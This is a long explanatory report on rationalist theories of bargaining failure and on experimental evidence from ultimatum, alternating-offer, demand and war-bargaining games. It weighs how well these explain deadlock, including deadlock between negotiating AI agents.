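# Disagreement in complete-information bargaining experiments and what it means for explaining deadlock between AI agents

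## Why deadlock is blamed on hidden information or broken promises

People bargain when they must divide something and each can refuse the division. A union and an employer bargain over wages, two litigants over a settlement, two states over a border. Sometimes they fail to agree, so the strike goes ahead or the case goes to trial, and they end up with less in total than an agreement would have given them. Disagreement, also called impasse or deadlock, here means bargaining that ends without a deal even though some deals would have left both sides better off.

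Disagreement is puzzling because it is wasteful. Whatever division a fight eventually produces, the two sides could have agreed on it at the start and avoided the losses from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) turns this observation into a test for theories of war. A war is wasteful after the fact even when the winner is glad to have fought it, so an explanation has to show what kept the two sides from settling beforehand. Many familiar explanations fail this test. No world government stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they fight when a settlement would leave both better off. It is also not enough that each side expected to gain more than it lost, since a settlement could have given each of them more still. The argument applies outside war too, and Fearon notes a parallel debate among legal scholars about why litigants pay for trials when they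 could have settled.

The same reasoning now extends to AI agents, programs that negotiate on behalf of people or firms. If two agents break off talks although several deals would have profited both, the theory suggests that one was hiding something or could not trust the other to keep a promise. Whether that explanation is sound depends on how often bargaining fails when nobody is hiding anything and somebody enforces the deal. Economists have studied that question with human subjects for more than forty years.

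### The range of deals that beat fighting

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, contest a prize whose value is set at 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them cA and cB respectively, in the same units as the prize. On average, fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. These are their disagreement payoffs, what each gets if there is no deal.

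Suppose a deal gives A the share x and leaves 1 − x for B. A prefers it to fighting if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, unless the limits of the prize cut it short, so a range exists whenever fighting costs either side anything.

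If the prize is 100, p = 0.7 and fighting costs each side 10, A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight and B expects 30 − 10 = 20. These payoffs total 80, which is 20 less than the prize because of the costs of fighting. Any deal that gives A more than 60 and less than 80 therefore leaves both better off. A 70–30 split, which matches the odds, gives each side 10 more than fighting would. An equal split falls outside the range because it would give A only 50, less than the 60 A expects from a fight.

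Fearon's own example is symmetrical. Two players divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and that each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any division from $31–$69 to $69–$31, and the equal split is in the middle of that range. The equal split also matches what each side's strength would get it, which would not be true if one side were more likely to win.

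The result depends on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks especially strong. The first is that the sides recognise there is a true probability of winning, even if they are unsure what it is. The second is that both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse over the stakes. The third is that the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

A bargaining range guarantees that there are deals both sides prefer to fighting, but the rules of bargaining determine which one they reach. If A can make a single final demand and knows B's costs, it will ask for 80, or slightly less, and B will accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes the opposite case, where the threatened side makes the offer. In our example, B would then concede 60 and keep 40, which is 20 more than it would get by fighting. However large the concession has to be, B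 prefers it to a fight because B gains everything the fight would have destroyed. The rules change the terms by 20 points, but neither case leads to a fight. This is the formal basis for the claim that bargainers who know each other's payoffs, and who can rely on a deal once it is made, should not deadlock.

(Fearon himself uses "deadlock" for something else, a situation in which no deal would beat fighting for both sides. He thinks that rational states hardly ever face it. The ordinary sense, failure in spite of an available deal, is the one that poses the puzzle.)

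### What might stand in the way

Fearon allows three mechanisms by which self-interested, calculating parties could miss a deal inside the range. The first is private information: one side knows something relevant to the bargain that the other does not, and has reason to misstate it. Suppose A cannot tell whether fighting would cost B 10 or 2, and thinks 10 is three times as likely. B would accept a demand of 72 in either case, but would accept 80 only if its cost were 10. A refusal leads to a fight worth 60 to A, so demanding 80 yields A 75 on average. A therefore does better to demand 80 and run a one-in-four risk of war. Asking B about its costs would not help, because a B with costs of 10 would gain 8 by claiming they were 2, and A knows this. Fearon proves for a model of this kind that a costless announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not choose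 among demands at random. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they can themselves raise the risk of war.

Ignorance alone does not explain deadlock, because two sides that had merely failed to exchange facts would have every reason to exchange them. The range of deals both would accept stays hidden because each side has a motive to misrepresent what it knows.

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it and nothing enforces it. This can happen even when both sides know everything. Suppose that striking first raises A's chance of winning from 70 to 85 percent, while a first strike by B lowers it to 55. A surprise attack is then worth 75 to A, so A will keep the peace only if the deal gives it at least that much. A surprise attack is worth 35 to B, so B will keep the peace only if A takes no more than 65. No division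 satisfies both. Both would still prefer a 70–30 split to an open war, but each would be tempted to break that agreement with a surprise attack. Preventive war is similar. A side whose power is growing cannot commit to keeping its demands modest once it is stronger, and its declining rival may attack now, less because it fears a later attack than because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept. Powell traces these cases to one condition, a shift in power larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the amount by which the whole prize exceeds what the two sides could secure by fighting. In the running example it is 20, and the first-strike advantage shifts A's odds by 30 points, from 55 to 85 percent.

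The third candidate explanation is indivisible stakes, which Fearon doubts. If only one prince can sit on a throne, both possible outcomes may fall outside the bargaining range. But parties can usually pay compensation, link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he reports, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. When parties do none of these things, he suspects that domestic politics is the obstacle rather than the nature of the stakes.

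Powell goes further and removes indivisibility from the list. Suppose our prize of 100 cannot be divided. If the two sides fight, A wins 70 percent of the time and each side loses 10 whatever the outcome, so fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. They could instead draw lots with a 70 percent chance for A, which is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. Both sides prefer the draw to a fight, but whoever loses the draw is left with nothing, and a fight would still be worth 60 to A or 20 to B. The loser then has reason to reopen the matter by force. Unlike litigants who accept binding arbitration, the parties have no way to bind themselves to the result. Powell therefore counts two rationalist approaches to the puzzle, not three, and the second is commitment.

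Fearon and Powell both consider, and set aside, the possibility that the sides simply fail to coordinate. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would have trouble reaching an outcome they both like best if coordination were their only problem. Powell grants that some models with complete information have costly equilibria as well as peaceful ones (an equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), but he considers them a weak answer without a theory of why the sides would end up in a costly one. These replies are persuasive when one peaceful outcome is best for everybody, but less so when there are many peaceful outcomes and the two sides rank them in opposite orders, as A and B do with every deal between 60 and 80.

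### Four games from the laboratory

Experimenters need situations simple enough to rule out the rationalist mechanisms and see whether people still deadlock. Most of these experiments use one of four games. In each game, the experimenter pays out whatever the players agree on, so nobody can renege.

The ultimatum game is the simplest of these games. One player proposes a division of a fixed sum, and the other either accepts it or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment, with sums that Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, gives as 4 or 10 German marks. Both players know the sum, the rules and what each gets after a refusal. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount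 possible. As Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, any division can be an equilibrium if the proposer believes a threat to refuse anything less. The prediction of a minimal offer depends on ruling out threats that a responder who cares only about money would not carry out. Fearon's game with a single final demand is also an ultimatum game, except that refusal leaves the players with 60 and 20 instead of nothing.

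In alternating-offer bargaining the players take turns to propose, and the total shrinks with each rejection. Such a game is solved by working backwards from the last round. In an early experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, which Güth and Kocher describe, there were two rounds and the second total was a quarter of the first. If the first total is 100, a responder who refuses becomes the proposer in an ultimatum game over 25 and can claim nearly all of it. He should therefore accept 25 at once, and the first player should offer that and keep 75. The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the version without a last round. If each delay multiplies the total's value to both players by δ, the first proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), about 53 out of 100 when δ is 0.9, and the other player accepts immediately. The shares depend on how much value is lost with each delay, but the theory always predicts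 that the players agree on the first offer.

In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a total, say 100, at the same time, and get what they demand only if the two shares add up to no more than the total. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both are paid, and neither could have done better by demanding something else. The same is true of 70 and 30, and of every other pair that adds up to exactly 100. But if one player expects a 60–40 split and demands 60, while the other expects an even split and demands 50, the demands add up to 110 and neither gets anything. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, points out that the game also has equilibria in which the players choose among demands at random and sometimes demand too much between them. Players who calculate and know all the payoffs can therefore still fail to agree, and hidden information and broken promises do not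 obviously explain why.

Real negotiators seldom follow such tidy procedures. In unstructured bargaining, players send offers or messages freely until a deadline. Alvin Roth and his collaborators designed the best-known version around 1980. Their subjects sat at separate computer terminals and could write to each other about almost anything except who they were. A player accepted a proposal by sending the same numbers back. If the players had not agreed when the on-screen clock ran out, the bargaining failed.

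Roth's subjects divided 100 lottery tickets rather than money. A player who obtained 70 tickets had a 70 percent chance of winning a cash prize set for that player, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. Roth used tickets because in theories such as Nash's, the outcome depends on each bargainer's attitude to risk, which an experimenter cannot see. If a player can end up with only the prize or nothing, attitude to risk should not matter, and the player should simply want as many tickets as possible. The number of tickets then measures exactly what each player wants, and both players can see it.

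Crawford reports that across three of these experiments, between 8 and 33 percent of the bargains ended in disagreement, even though the feasible divisions and the players' preferences over tickets were public knowledge. The 33 percent figure comes from a condition in which the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player knew only his own, and the $5 player did not know that the other was uninformed. It is therefore not the baseline disagreement rate, which is the share of bargains that fail even when both sides know the payoffs and the deal is enforced.

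### Knowing the payoffs and knowing the person

"Complete information" has two meanings in this literature, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference. In the theorist's stricter sense, bargainers have complete information when they know one another's preferences over the possible outcomes (Roth, 1986, *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*). In the experimenter's weaker sense, both players know the rules, the feasible deals and what each deal pays to each of them, and each knows that the other knows. An experimenter can announce all of this, but nobody can announce how a particular stranger feels about being offered 10 out of 100.

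The two meanings coincide if players care only about their own earnings, because a player who knows what a deal pays the other side then also knows how the other side ranks it. Roth had players bargain over lottery tickets to try to close the gap between the two meanings. Each player only needed to know that the other preferred more tickets, so by the theorist's definition their information was complete whether or not they knew the size of each other's cash prizes. Telling them about the prizes should therefore have changed nothing, but it changed the agreements they reached. Roth concluded that a theory of how people actually bargain has to include information beyond what the formal definition requires.

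The ultimatum game shows the gap even more clearly. Güth and Kocher recall the psychologist Amnon Rapoport claiming that it was among the most complex games in experimental economics. The claim makes sense even though the game has only two players and two moves, because many different motives may lie behind an offer or a refusal. A proposer who keeps 90 and offers 10 knows exactly what each answer will pay, but not whether this responder would rather they both get nothing. One may describe her as lacking private information about the responder's type, or as facing a motive that the rationalist theory left out. Which description is better is a separate question.

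### From a deadlock to its cause

This report examines the inference that when two parties fail to agree, even though available deals would have paid both of them more, either one had private information and a reason to misstate it, or one could not commit to keeping the bargain. The inference rests on the premise that parties who know each other's payoffs and can rely on enforcement do not fail in this way.

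Fearon argues only that these mechanisms exhaust the plausible explanations if the parties are rational and each acts as a single agent. He says that irrationality and domestic politics may matter just as much in practice. He also suspects that limited powers of reasoning explain more disagreements about military strength than secret information does, since he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because an adversary stood firm in a crisis. Even if rational parties would need one of these reasons to deadlock, claiming that particular parties had one requires further evidence about them.

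In the earlier example of the prize of 100, A and B both know that A has a 70% chance of winning a fight, that fighting costs each of them 10, and that a court would enforce any agreement they sign. B demands half. A refuses because it expects to get more than that by fighting. B won't accept less than half, so they fight, with expected payoffs of 60 for A and 20 for B. An observer who infers a hidden cost or an unreliable promise from the fight would be wrong. B may have held out for any of several reasons that look the same from the outside: it may have found an unequal share insulting, assumed that A would settle on half as the obvious number, believed it had a right to half, or deliberately gambled that A would give way first.

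## The rationalist position and its laboratory tests

A defender of the rationalist position can grant that bargainers take offence, misjudge each other and gamble. From a few assumptions, the theory still predicts that deals will fail when one side has private information or can't be held to its promises, and not otherwise. People who explain deadlock by pride or stubbornness can seldom say in advance which disputes will end badly.

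The predictions can also be tested by experiment. An experimenter can keep the prize and the cost of fighting the same and remove only the enforcement. If the theory is right, wars should appear where there were none before.

### Taking away the enforcement

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) reports this test, and Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), gives the details. Seventy Harvard students played the leaders of two countries, A and B, bargaining over a prize of 10 points. In the first stage the countries were equally strong, so a war would give each 5 points, minus a cost of 2. In the second stage A was stronger, so a war would give A 7 points and B 3, with the same cost to each. B could therefore get 3 points by fighting early but only 1 by fighting late.

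Player A first demanded a share of the prize, and player B either agreed or went to war. If B agreed, A made a second demand and B chose again. The computer held A to its first demand under enforcement, but A could raise it otherwise.

Backward induction predicts that war will break out every time without enforcement and never with it. Without enforcement, A will demand 9 in the second stage, since B can then get only 1 by fighting. B foresees this, disregards whatever A promised at the start and fights at once. Each ends up with 3 points, whereas an even split would have given them 5 each. With enforcement, A demands 7, and B accepts the remaining 3, as much as it would get from war. The shift in strength is worth 2 points, less than the surplus of 4, but it is enough to cause war here because A has nothing to give B in the first stage to compensate it in advance.

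Each student played ten rounds against changing opponents, five with enforcement and five without. Half the students began with enforcement. Quek also split the students into two groups. One group knew that war cost each side 2 points. Players in the other group saw only their own cost and believed that their opponent's could be anything from 0 to 4. Each point was worth 50 cents in the rounds the computer picked for payment.

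War ended 59% of the games without enforcement and 20% of the games with it. The thesis breaks these figures down by what the players knew:

| Share of games ending in war | Costs of war known | Opponent's cost hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 17% | 23% |
| No enforcement | 63% | 55% |

After the fifth round, the war rate also rose from 22% to 67% among players who lost enforcement and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained it. Players' individual choices fit the argument too. Once stronger, A went back on its first demand 93% of the time, and 89% of the wars without enforcement broke out in the first stage, before A could do so. In five later rounds, everyone knew the costs and B could declare war before hearing A's demand. War ended 73% of those games without enforcement and 8% of those with it.

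Students playing for a few dollars differ greatly from governments, and Quek also looked for the same reasoning in the records of Japan's top-level conferences in 1941. The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* compares records from before and after the American oil embargo that August. In July the leaders accepted that war with Britain and the United States might come, but they heard no specific plan to attack the United States. By September several of them were arguing that Japan was growing weaker by the day and that any concession would only bring further American demands. Leaders who already want a war also have reason to say that time is short, and Quek does not claim that this reasoning explains the whole war. But the argument made in September is the same one that leads B to fight in the first stage.

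### Hiding the cost of war and the size of the prize

Hiding the costs of war made almost no difference to the war rate, which was 39% among players who did not know their opponents' costs and 40% among those who did. The differences within each row of the table are not statistically significant. Quek cautions that the effect of private information should be harder to detect than the effect of removing enforcement, because the theory predicts certain war without enforcement, whereas private information adds only a risk of war. Quek also notes that the result covers only a narrow range of costs.

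The design gives a further reason for caution, because players in the second group believed that costs varied when Quek had set everybody's cost at 2. Suppose A bargains under enforcement and thinks B's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 4. A demand of 5 is safe and yields 5. A demand of 6 leads to war only if B's cost is 0, so it yields 6 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, or 5.4 on average. A demand of 7 also averages 5.4, with a two-in-five risk of war. A therefore has good reason to run some risk. But a B with a cost of 2 gains by accepting a demand of 6 and loses nothing by accepting 7. Although the players were uncertain about their opponents, none of them faced one whose cost was low enough to make war better than accepting such a demand. On these numbers, the theory predicted little or no extra war in the experiment as Quek ran it, so the lack of an effect is only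 weak evidence against the private-information explanation.

Experiments that hide the size of the prize, and actually vary it, give a different picture. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher ran an early one in 1991, which Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, describe as the closest precursor to their own. Two players bargained freely, with messages, over a total that could take either of two sizes, and only one of them knew which. In theory, failures to agree, or strikes, should occur over the small total only when the ratio of the small total to the large one is lower than the probability of the large one. Suppose the total is $1 or $6 with equal chances. An uninformed player who accepts whatever a $1 total allows always gets a deal but never earns more than $1. One who holds out for nearly $6 gets nothing half the time but still averages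 nearly $3. If the totals were $4 and $6, holding out would average nearly $3, while a safe demand could bring nearly $4. According to Camerer and colleagues, the 1991 results agreed qualitatively with the theory.

Camerer and colleagues extended the design to six totals, from $1 to $6, all equally likely. In two California laboratories, 110 subjects each played 120 rounds with changing partners. Each pair had ten seconds to agree on what the uninformed player would receive, and both players got nothing if time ran out. They used mouse clicks to move their offers along a scale.

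The theory predicts more failures when the total is small. An informed player who sees $6 would like to pretend that it is $5 and pay $2.50 instead of $3, and she would always do so if the pretence always worked. But if bargains over $5 fail one time in seven, pretending leaves her with $3.50 six times out of seven, an average of $3. She gets the same by admitting to $6, so she has no reason to pretend. Repeating this calculation down to $1 gives the middle column of the table below, which assumes that players always split the total equally. The last column assumes instead that they avoid every failure they can, in which case the uninformed player receives $2 from any total of $4 or more.

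| Total | Disagreement observed | Predicted with equal splits | Predicted with fewest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 71% | 60% |
| $2 | 52% | 57% | 40% |
| $3 | 46% | 43% | 20% |
| $4 | 31% | 29% | 0% |
| $5 | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |

Disagreement fell steadily as the total grew, as it should if private information causes disagreement. Few people would have guessed this pattern without the theory. The disagreement rates themselves fit less well. Both versions predict that players bargaining over $6 will always agree, but they failed to agree 19% of the time. Because no pair bargained with the total known to both, we also cannot tell how many of the failures were due to hidden information. Camerer and colleagues found at least one other influence. A deal was less likely when each player had settled on half of a different possible total, and they suggest that such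 pairs failed to coordinate.

### Wars with nothing hidden and no promise to break

The rationalist theory predicts no war in one of Quek's conditions, in which the players knew all the costs and the computer enforced A's demand. Neither player had private information or could break a promise, yet 17% of these games (about 15 of 90) ended in war.

In the first three rounds under enforcement, 67%, 100% and 80% of failures followed an offer of exactly 3 points, the amount B would get from war. In the theory, B accepts such an offer even though it gains nothing. But B also lost nothing by refusing, and its refusal left A 4 points worse off. A could have protected itself by demanding slightly less. If B refuses an offer of 3 with probability q, demanding 7 earns A 7 − 4q on average. Demanding 6 earns A 6, provided B accepts any offer better than war. The smaller demand is therefore better when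 q exceeds 1/4.

Players took both roles during the session, so they could learn about this risk from either side. By rounds eight to ten, the war rate under enforcement, averaged over the two information groups, had fallen to 6%, close to the 8% in the later rounds with known costs. A rationalist could say on this evidence that the theory describes experienced players quite well.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, found far more of the fighting that the theory does not predict. Students in Nanjing bargained over 10 tokens in each of two stages. A rising player made the offers, and a declining player accepted them or fought. A fight in either stage cancelled the offers, put all 20 tokens at stake and cost each player 5. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second, so fighting early was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens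 to that player on average. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage, and a declining player who accepted them could not count on anything more in the second.

In this version, 56.6% of the games ended in an early fight. Abbink and colleagues then tested two changes separately, either of which should have brought peace. When they cut the declining player's early chance of winning to 70%, fighting was worth only 9 tokens, which the rising player could match immediately, and the rate fell to 41.0%. When they kept the chance at 80% but let the rising player commit to its second offer in advance, the rate fell to 44.3%. Both changes reduced fighting, as predicted, but most of it remained.

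Low offers explain some of the remaining fights. When rising players committed to fewer than 11 tokens in all, declining players fought 59.8% of the time. But they also fought 31.8% of the time after commitments of 11 or more, which the theory counts as sufficient. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because a fight meant an 80% chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5, and a cautious player would rather have 11 for certain. An offer of 11 out of 20 is not obviously stingy either, although a player with an 80% chance of winning may feel they deserve more.

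Other experiments varied the balance of strength. In *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining*, Sieberg, Clark and colleagues (2013) studied bargaining over several stages in which each side had some chance of winning if the talks failed. In theory, players should demand the most the other side would concede and agree without delay, however unequal the odds. In the experiment, demands responded less to the odds than the theory predicts, and conflict broke out in a significant proportion of interactions at every degree of inequality.

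Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) found that inequality in strength mattered only under some bargaining rules. When players chose their own demands, greater inequality made them more likely to fight. It had no effect when the proposed division came from outside, as it would from a mediator. Herbst and colleagues attribute this difference to strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about what the other will do. Such doubt can remain even when both players know every payoff, as in the Nash demand game.

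### Reading the remainder as error

A rationalist can reply that people make mistakes, but fewer with practice. Sieberg and colleagues tested the first half of this reply by fitting a logit quantal response model to their data. In this model, players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and they do so less often when it would lower their payoff more. Each player also allows for the other's mistakes. The model adds a single parameter to standard theory, and it reproduced both the muted demands and the conflict that the researchers had observed.

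Quek's game shows how such a model works. Let d be the number of points by which accepting an offer beats war for B. In the logit version, B fights with probability 1/(1 + e^(λd)), where λ measures how reliably B picks the better option. At λ = 0 B chooses at random, and as λ grows B comes closer to always picking the better option, as standard theory assumes. If an offer only matches the war payoff, d is 0 and B fights half the time, however high λ is. With λ at 1.6, B refuses an offer of 4 points about 17% of the time and an offer of 5 about 4% of the time. If A knows this, its best demand is 6, which leaves B with 4 and leads to war in about 17% of games. That is also the rate in Quek's table. In this simplified version, where only B makes mistakes, a fall in the war rate to 6% would mean that λ had risen to about 2.75. The model represents learning as such a rise in λ.

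Some of the evidence from Nanjing also fits this reading. A token was worth about three American cents, so a player who fought over an adequate offer often gave up very little. Abbink and colleagues also ran a version in which fighting cost each player 9 tokens instead of 5. In that version, early fights almost disappeared when the rising player offered all it could in the first stage, which is what we would expect if people take more care when mistakes are more expensive. Standard theory also explains the change, because a fight was now worth only 7 tokens to the declining player, well below an offer of 10.

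If inexperience is the cause, though, practice should remove most of the failures. In the experiment by Camerer and colleagues, it removed few. The deal rate was only about 3.5 percentage points higher in the second 60 rounds than in the first 60, and failures remained common for every total even in the final rounds. Private information can explain the failures when the total was small, but not when it was $6, where both versions of the theory predict that everyone will agree.

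A theory of error also has to explain which offers people refuse. In the two Nanjing versions without commitment, declining players who had not fought in the first stage fought in the second 11.0% and 12.3% of the time. Fighting that late was worth 1 token on average, and the rising players never offered fewer than 3 in total, so these players always gave up money by fighting. They did so mostly when the two offers added up to less than 10 tokens, half of the 20 available. A quantal response model also predicts more refusals of low offers, since refusing them costs less, but it predicts a gradual decline as offers improve, with no particular change at half. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players cared about a fair allocation even at their own expense.

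The same ambiguity affects the tied offers in Quek's experiment. A player B who is offered 3 points earns 3 either way, by accepting a 7–3 division or by fighting and leaving both sides with 3. A player who errs would fight about half the time, while one who dislikes earning less than the other side would fight nearly always, and a handful of early refusals are too few to distinguish the two. An experimenter has to make refusal lower B's own earnings and see whether people still refuse.

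## Rejection of unequal offers

A responder in the ultimatum game who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to leave the proposer with nothing. According to the fairness explanation of deadlock, which is based on choices like this, people reject profitable deals because they find the terms unfair and would rather both sides get nothing.

Such a refusal can occur even when both players know all the facts about the money and neither has to rely on a promise the other might break. It is also harder to dismiss as a mistake than the refusals in Quek's experiment, where players who fought instead of accepting 3 points gave up nothing by doing so.

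### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

In the experiment by Güth and colleagues, some students refused offers that a player who cares only about money would accept. According to Falk, the 21 proposers in the first session offered 37% of the sum on average, and seven of them offered exactly half. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) report in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* that responders refused just under 10% of these offers, including one of 1.20 marks out of 4. When the students played again a week later, only two proposers offered half, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

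Oosterbeek and his co-authors pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders refused 16.2% of offers, though refusal rates ranged from zero to 40% across experiments. In a newer meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues likewise found an average offer of about 40%. They also found that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

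Proposers seldom make the offers that responders dislike most, so the 16% figure measures how often responders refuse after proposers have already tried to avoid a refusal. The rate also depends on the procedure. It was about 13 percentage points higher, other things equal, in experiments where responders had to state in advance which offers they would accept.

Proposers who offer 40% may be generous, or they may fear a refusal. The dictator game separates these motives by taking away the responder's veto. If generosity were the whole explanation, people would give as much in the dictator game as in the ultimatum game, but they give less. In a 1994 dictator experiment by Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, about 20% of the subjects gave half, another 20% gave nothing and the rest gave something in between. In ultimatum games, about 70% of offers are between 40% and half. Much of proposers'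 apparent fairness is therefore fear of a refusal, and the case for fairness as a cause of deadlock rests mainly on how responders behave.

Responders apply different standards in different places. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered only 26% on average, but responders refused 5% of the offers. In two experiments in Papua New Guinea, the average offer was about 40% and responders refused a third. The samples are small, but Oosterbeek and colleagues found significant differences across regions in how often people refused, and no significant differences in how much they offered. They could not trace the refusals to national measures of individualism, trust or income. One reading is that responders compare an offer with what they have reason to expect from their neighbours, so whether 26% is insulting can depend on the place.

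In most of these games people divide a gain, but in a strike or a lawsuit the two sides often have to decide who will bear a loss. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, covers games in which people divide losses of money, time or physical well-being. Responders demanded significantly more in these games than in games about gains, so the usual refusal rate may underestimate how often people refuse offers in such disputes.

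### The price of being behind

A dislike of unfair terms explains little unless we can say how strong it is and which offers it rules out. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, supply a formula. A player who earns x while the other player earns y values the outcome at

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α, which can be called envy, measures how much the player minds being behind, and β measures how much he minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, and that it is below 1, since a player with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce his lead.

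In an ultimatum game over 10, a responder who accepts an offer s of less than 5 ends up 10 − 2s behind the proposer, who keeps 10 − s. Accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s) to her, where α is the weight she puts on being behind. Refusing is worth 0, because both players get nothing and neither is behind. She therefore accepts only if s is at least 10α/(1 + 2α), which is 3.33 when α = 1. At that α she would refuse an offer of 3, because it would leave her 4 behind and accepting would be worth 3 − 4 = −1.

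The same condition can be stated as how much the proposer must lose for each dollar the responder gives up. A responder with α = 1 rejects an offer if the proposer loses at least $2 for each dollar she gives up, so she refuses $3, which costs the proposer $7. With α = 4, a loss of at least $1.25 per dollar is enough. However large α is, she never holds out for more than $5, because an equal split gives her nothing to envy.

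Fehr and Schmidt suggest the following mix of people:

| Envy (α) | Smallest acceptable share of 10 | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything positive | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 30% |
| 1 | 3.33 | 30% |
| 4 | 4.44 | 10% |

These percentages were chosen to match ultimatum game results, so the fit with that game is no evidence for the formula. A better test is whether the formula, with the same table of percentages, also predicts how subjects behave in other games.

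In a market experiment, Roth and several co-authors had nine proposers compete to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries where they ran it, the responder was taking almost the whole sum after five or six rounds. An envious proposer can't prevent this, because if he refuses to bid high, someone else makes the deal, and he gets nothing and still has less than the responder. The formula gives this outcome for any values of α and β.

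Fair divisions also disappeared in the reverse arrangement, where Güth, Marchand and Rullière had one proposer face several competing responders. By the fifth and last round, 71% of the responders were willing to accept nothing. With five responders drawn from the mix in the table, there is an 83% chance that at least one has no envy and will take any offer. Once one responder will accept, the others gain nothing by refusing. The comparison is rough, since the 83% is for groups and the 71% is for individuals, and Fehr and Schmidt themselves call their tests crude. But it is hard to see how a simple rule such as "refuse less than a fifth" could account for both kinds of game. Envy gives people a reason to refuse only when refusing lowers the other side's payoff, as it does whenever two parties bargain alone.

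The formula does worse in the dictator game. It predicts that people give either half or nothing, depending on whether β is above or below 0.5, but most subjects in the 1994 experiment gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reply that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster as the lead grows, which would make intermediate gifts sensible. This change does not affect α, so the responder's minimum acceptable offer stays the same.

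The important result for deadlock is that the two players always agree when the proposer knows α. Fehr and Schmidt prove that he then offers exactly the responder's minimum, or half if his own β is above 0.5, and that she accepts. If α = 1, a proposer who offers the minimum keeps 6.67. Envy changes how the money is divided, much as a better alternative to the deal would. The responder refuses only if the proposer is unsure of α and asks for too much.

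### Resenting the offer or the proposer

The formula depends only on payoffs, so an offer of 2 out of 10 has the same value to the responder regardless of who made it or why. Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1995 test of this by Sally Blount, who used two kinds of ultimatum game. In one, the proposer chose the offer. In the other, a random device chose it, and the responder knew this.

Some responders refused unequal offers even when the random device had made them. They could not have been punishing a greedy proposer, so their refusals are good evidence that some people dislike inequality itself. But responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer. The amounts were the same in both games, so a dislike of unequal amounts can't explain the difference.

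*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment that kept a human proposer but varied the other offer he could make. He could always propose 8 for himself and 2 for the responder. Responders refused this split much more often when he could have offered an equal one than when his only alternative was to keep all 10, in which case 8/2 was the more generous option. A theory based only on final payoffs predicts the same refusal rate in both cases.

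Fehr and Schmidt had anticipated this objection. They argue that α can stand for resentment at a bad intention as well as dislike of the outcome, because people usually infer the intention from how unequal the offer is. Matthew Rabin had earlier modeled intentions directly, but his model covers only two-player games with simultaneous moves. Fehr and Schmidt's shorthand works as long as people choose their own offers and have similar alternatives. Otherwise, α is no longer a fixed trait that one could measure in one game and apply to another. However, Fehr and Schmidt also cite two studies by Bolton and his co-authors that found no sign that intentions mattered.

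If intentions do matter, a weak player may reject harsh terms from an opponent but accept the same terms from a mediator, because the player can blame the opponent for them but not the mediator. This would be a second explanation, besides strategic uncertainty, for why Herbst and his co-authors found that unequal strength led to more fighting only when players made their own demands.

### Refusing an offer and then asking for less

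An ultimatum game ends with the refusal, so the responder never shows what she wanted instead. In alternating-offer bargaining she makes the next proposal.

The first such experiments were meant to defend standard theory. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton thought that people had rejected the theory too hastily because of the ultimatum results, and they ran the two-round game described earlier, in which the theory predicts that the first player will offer 25 out of 100. First-time players mostly offered closer to half. When responders then took the role of first player, they tended to offer about 25. Falk presents the study as the argument that standard theory predicts well after all.

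Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel replied in 1988 with an experiment that included longer games. Their subjects also behaved as predicted in two-round games, but not in games of three or five rounds. In those, they tended to offer whatever total would be left in the second round, as though the game would end then. This rule of thumb gives the same answer as backward induction in a two-round game, so the prediction's earlier success may have owed less to subjects' reasoning than it seemed.

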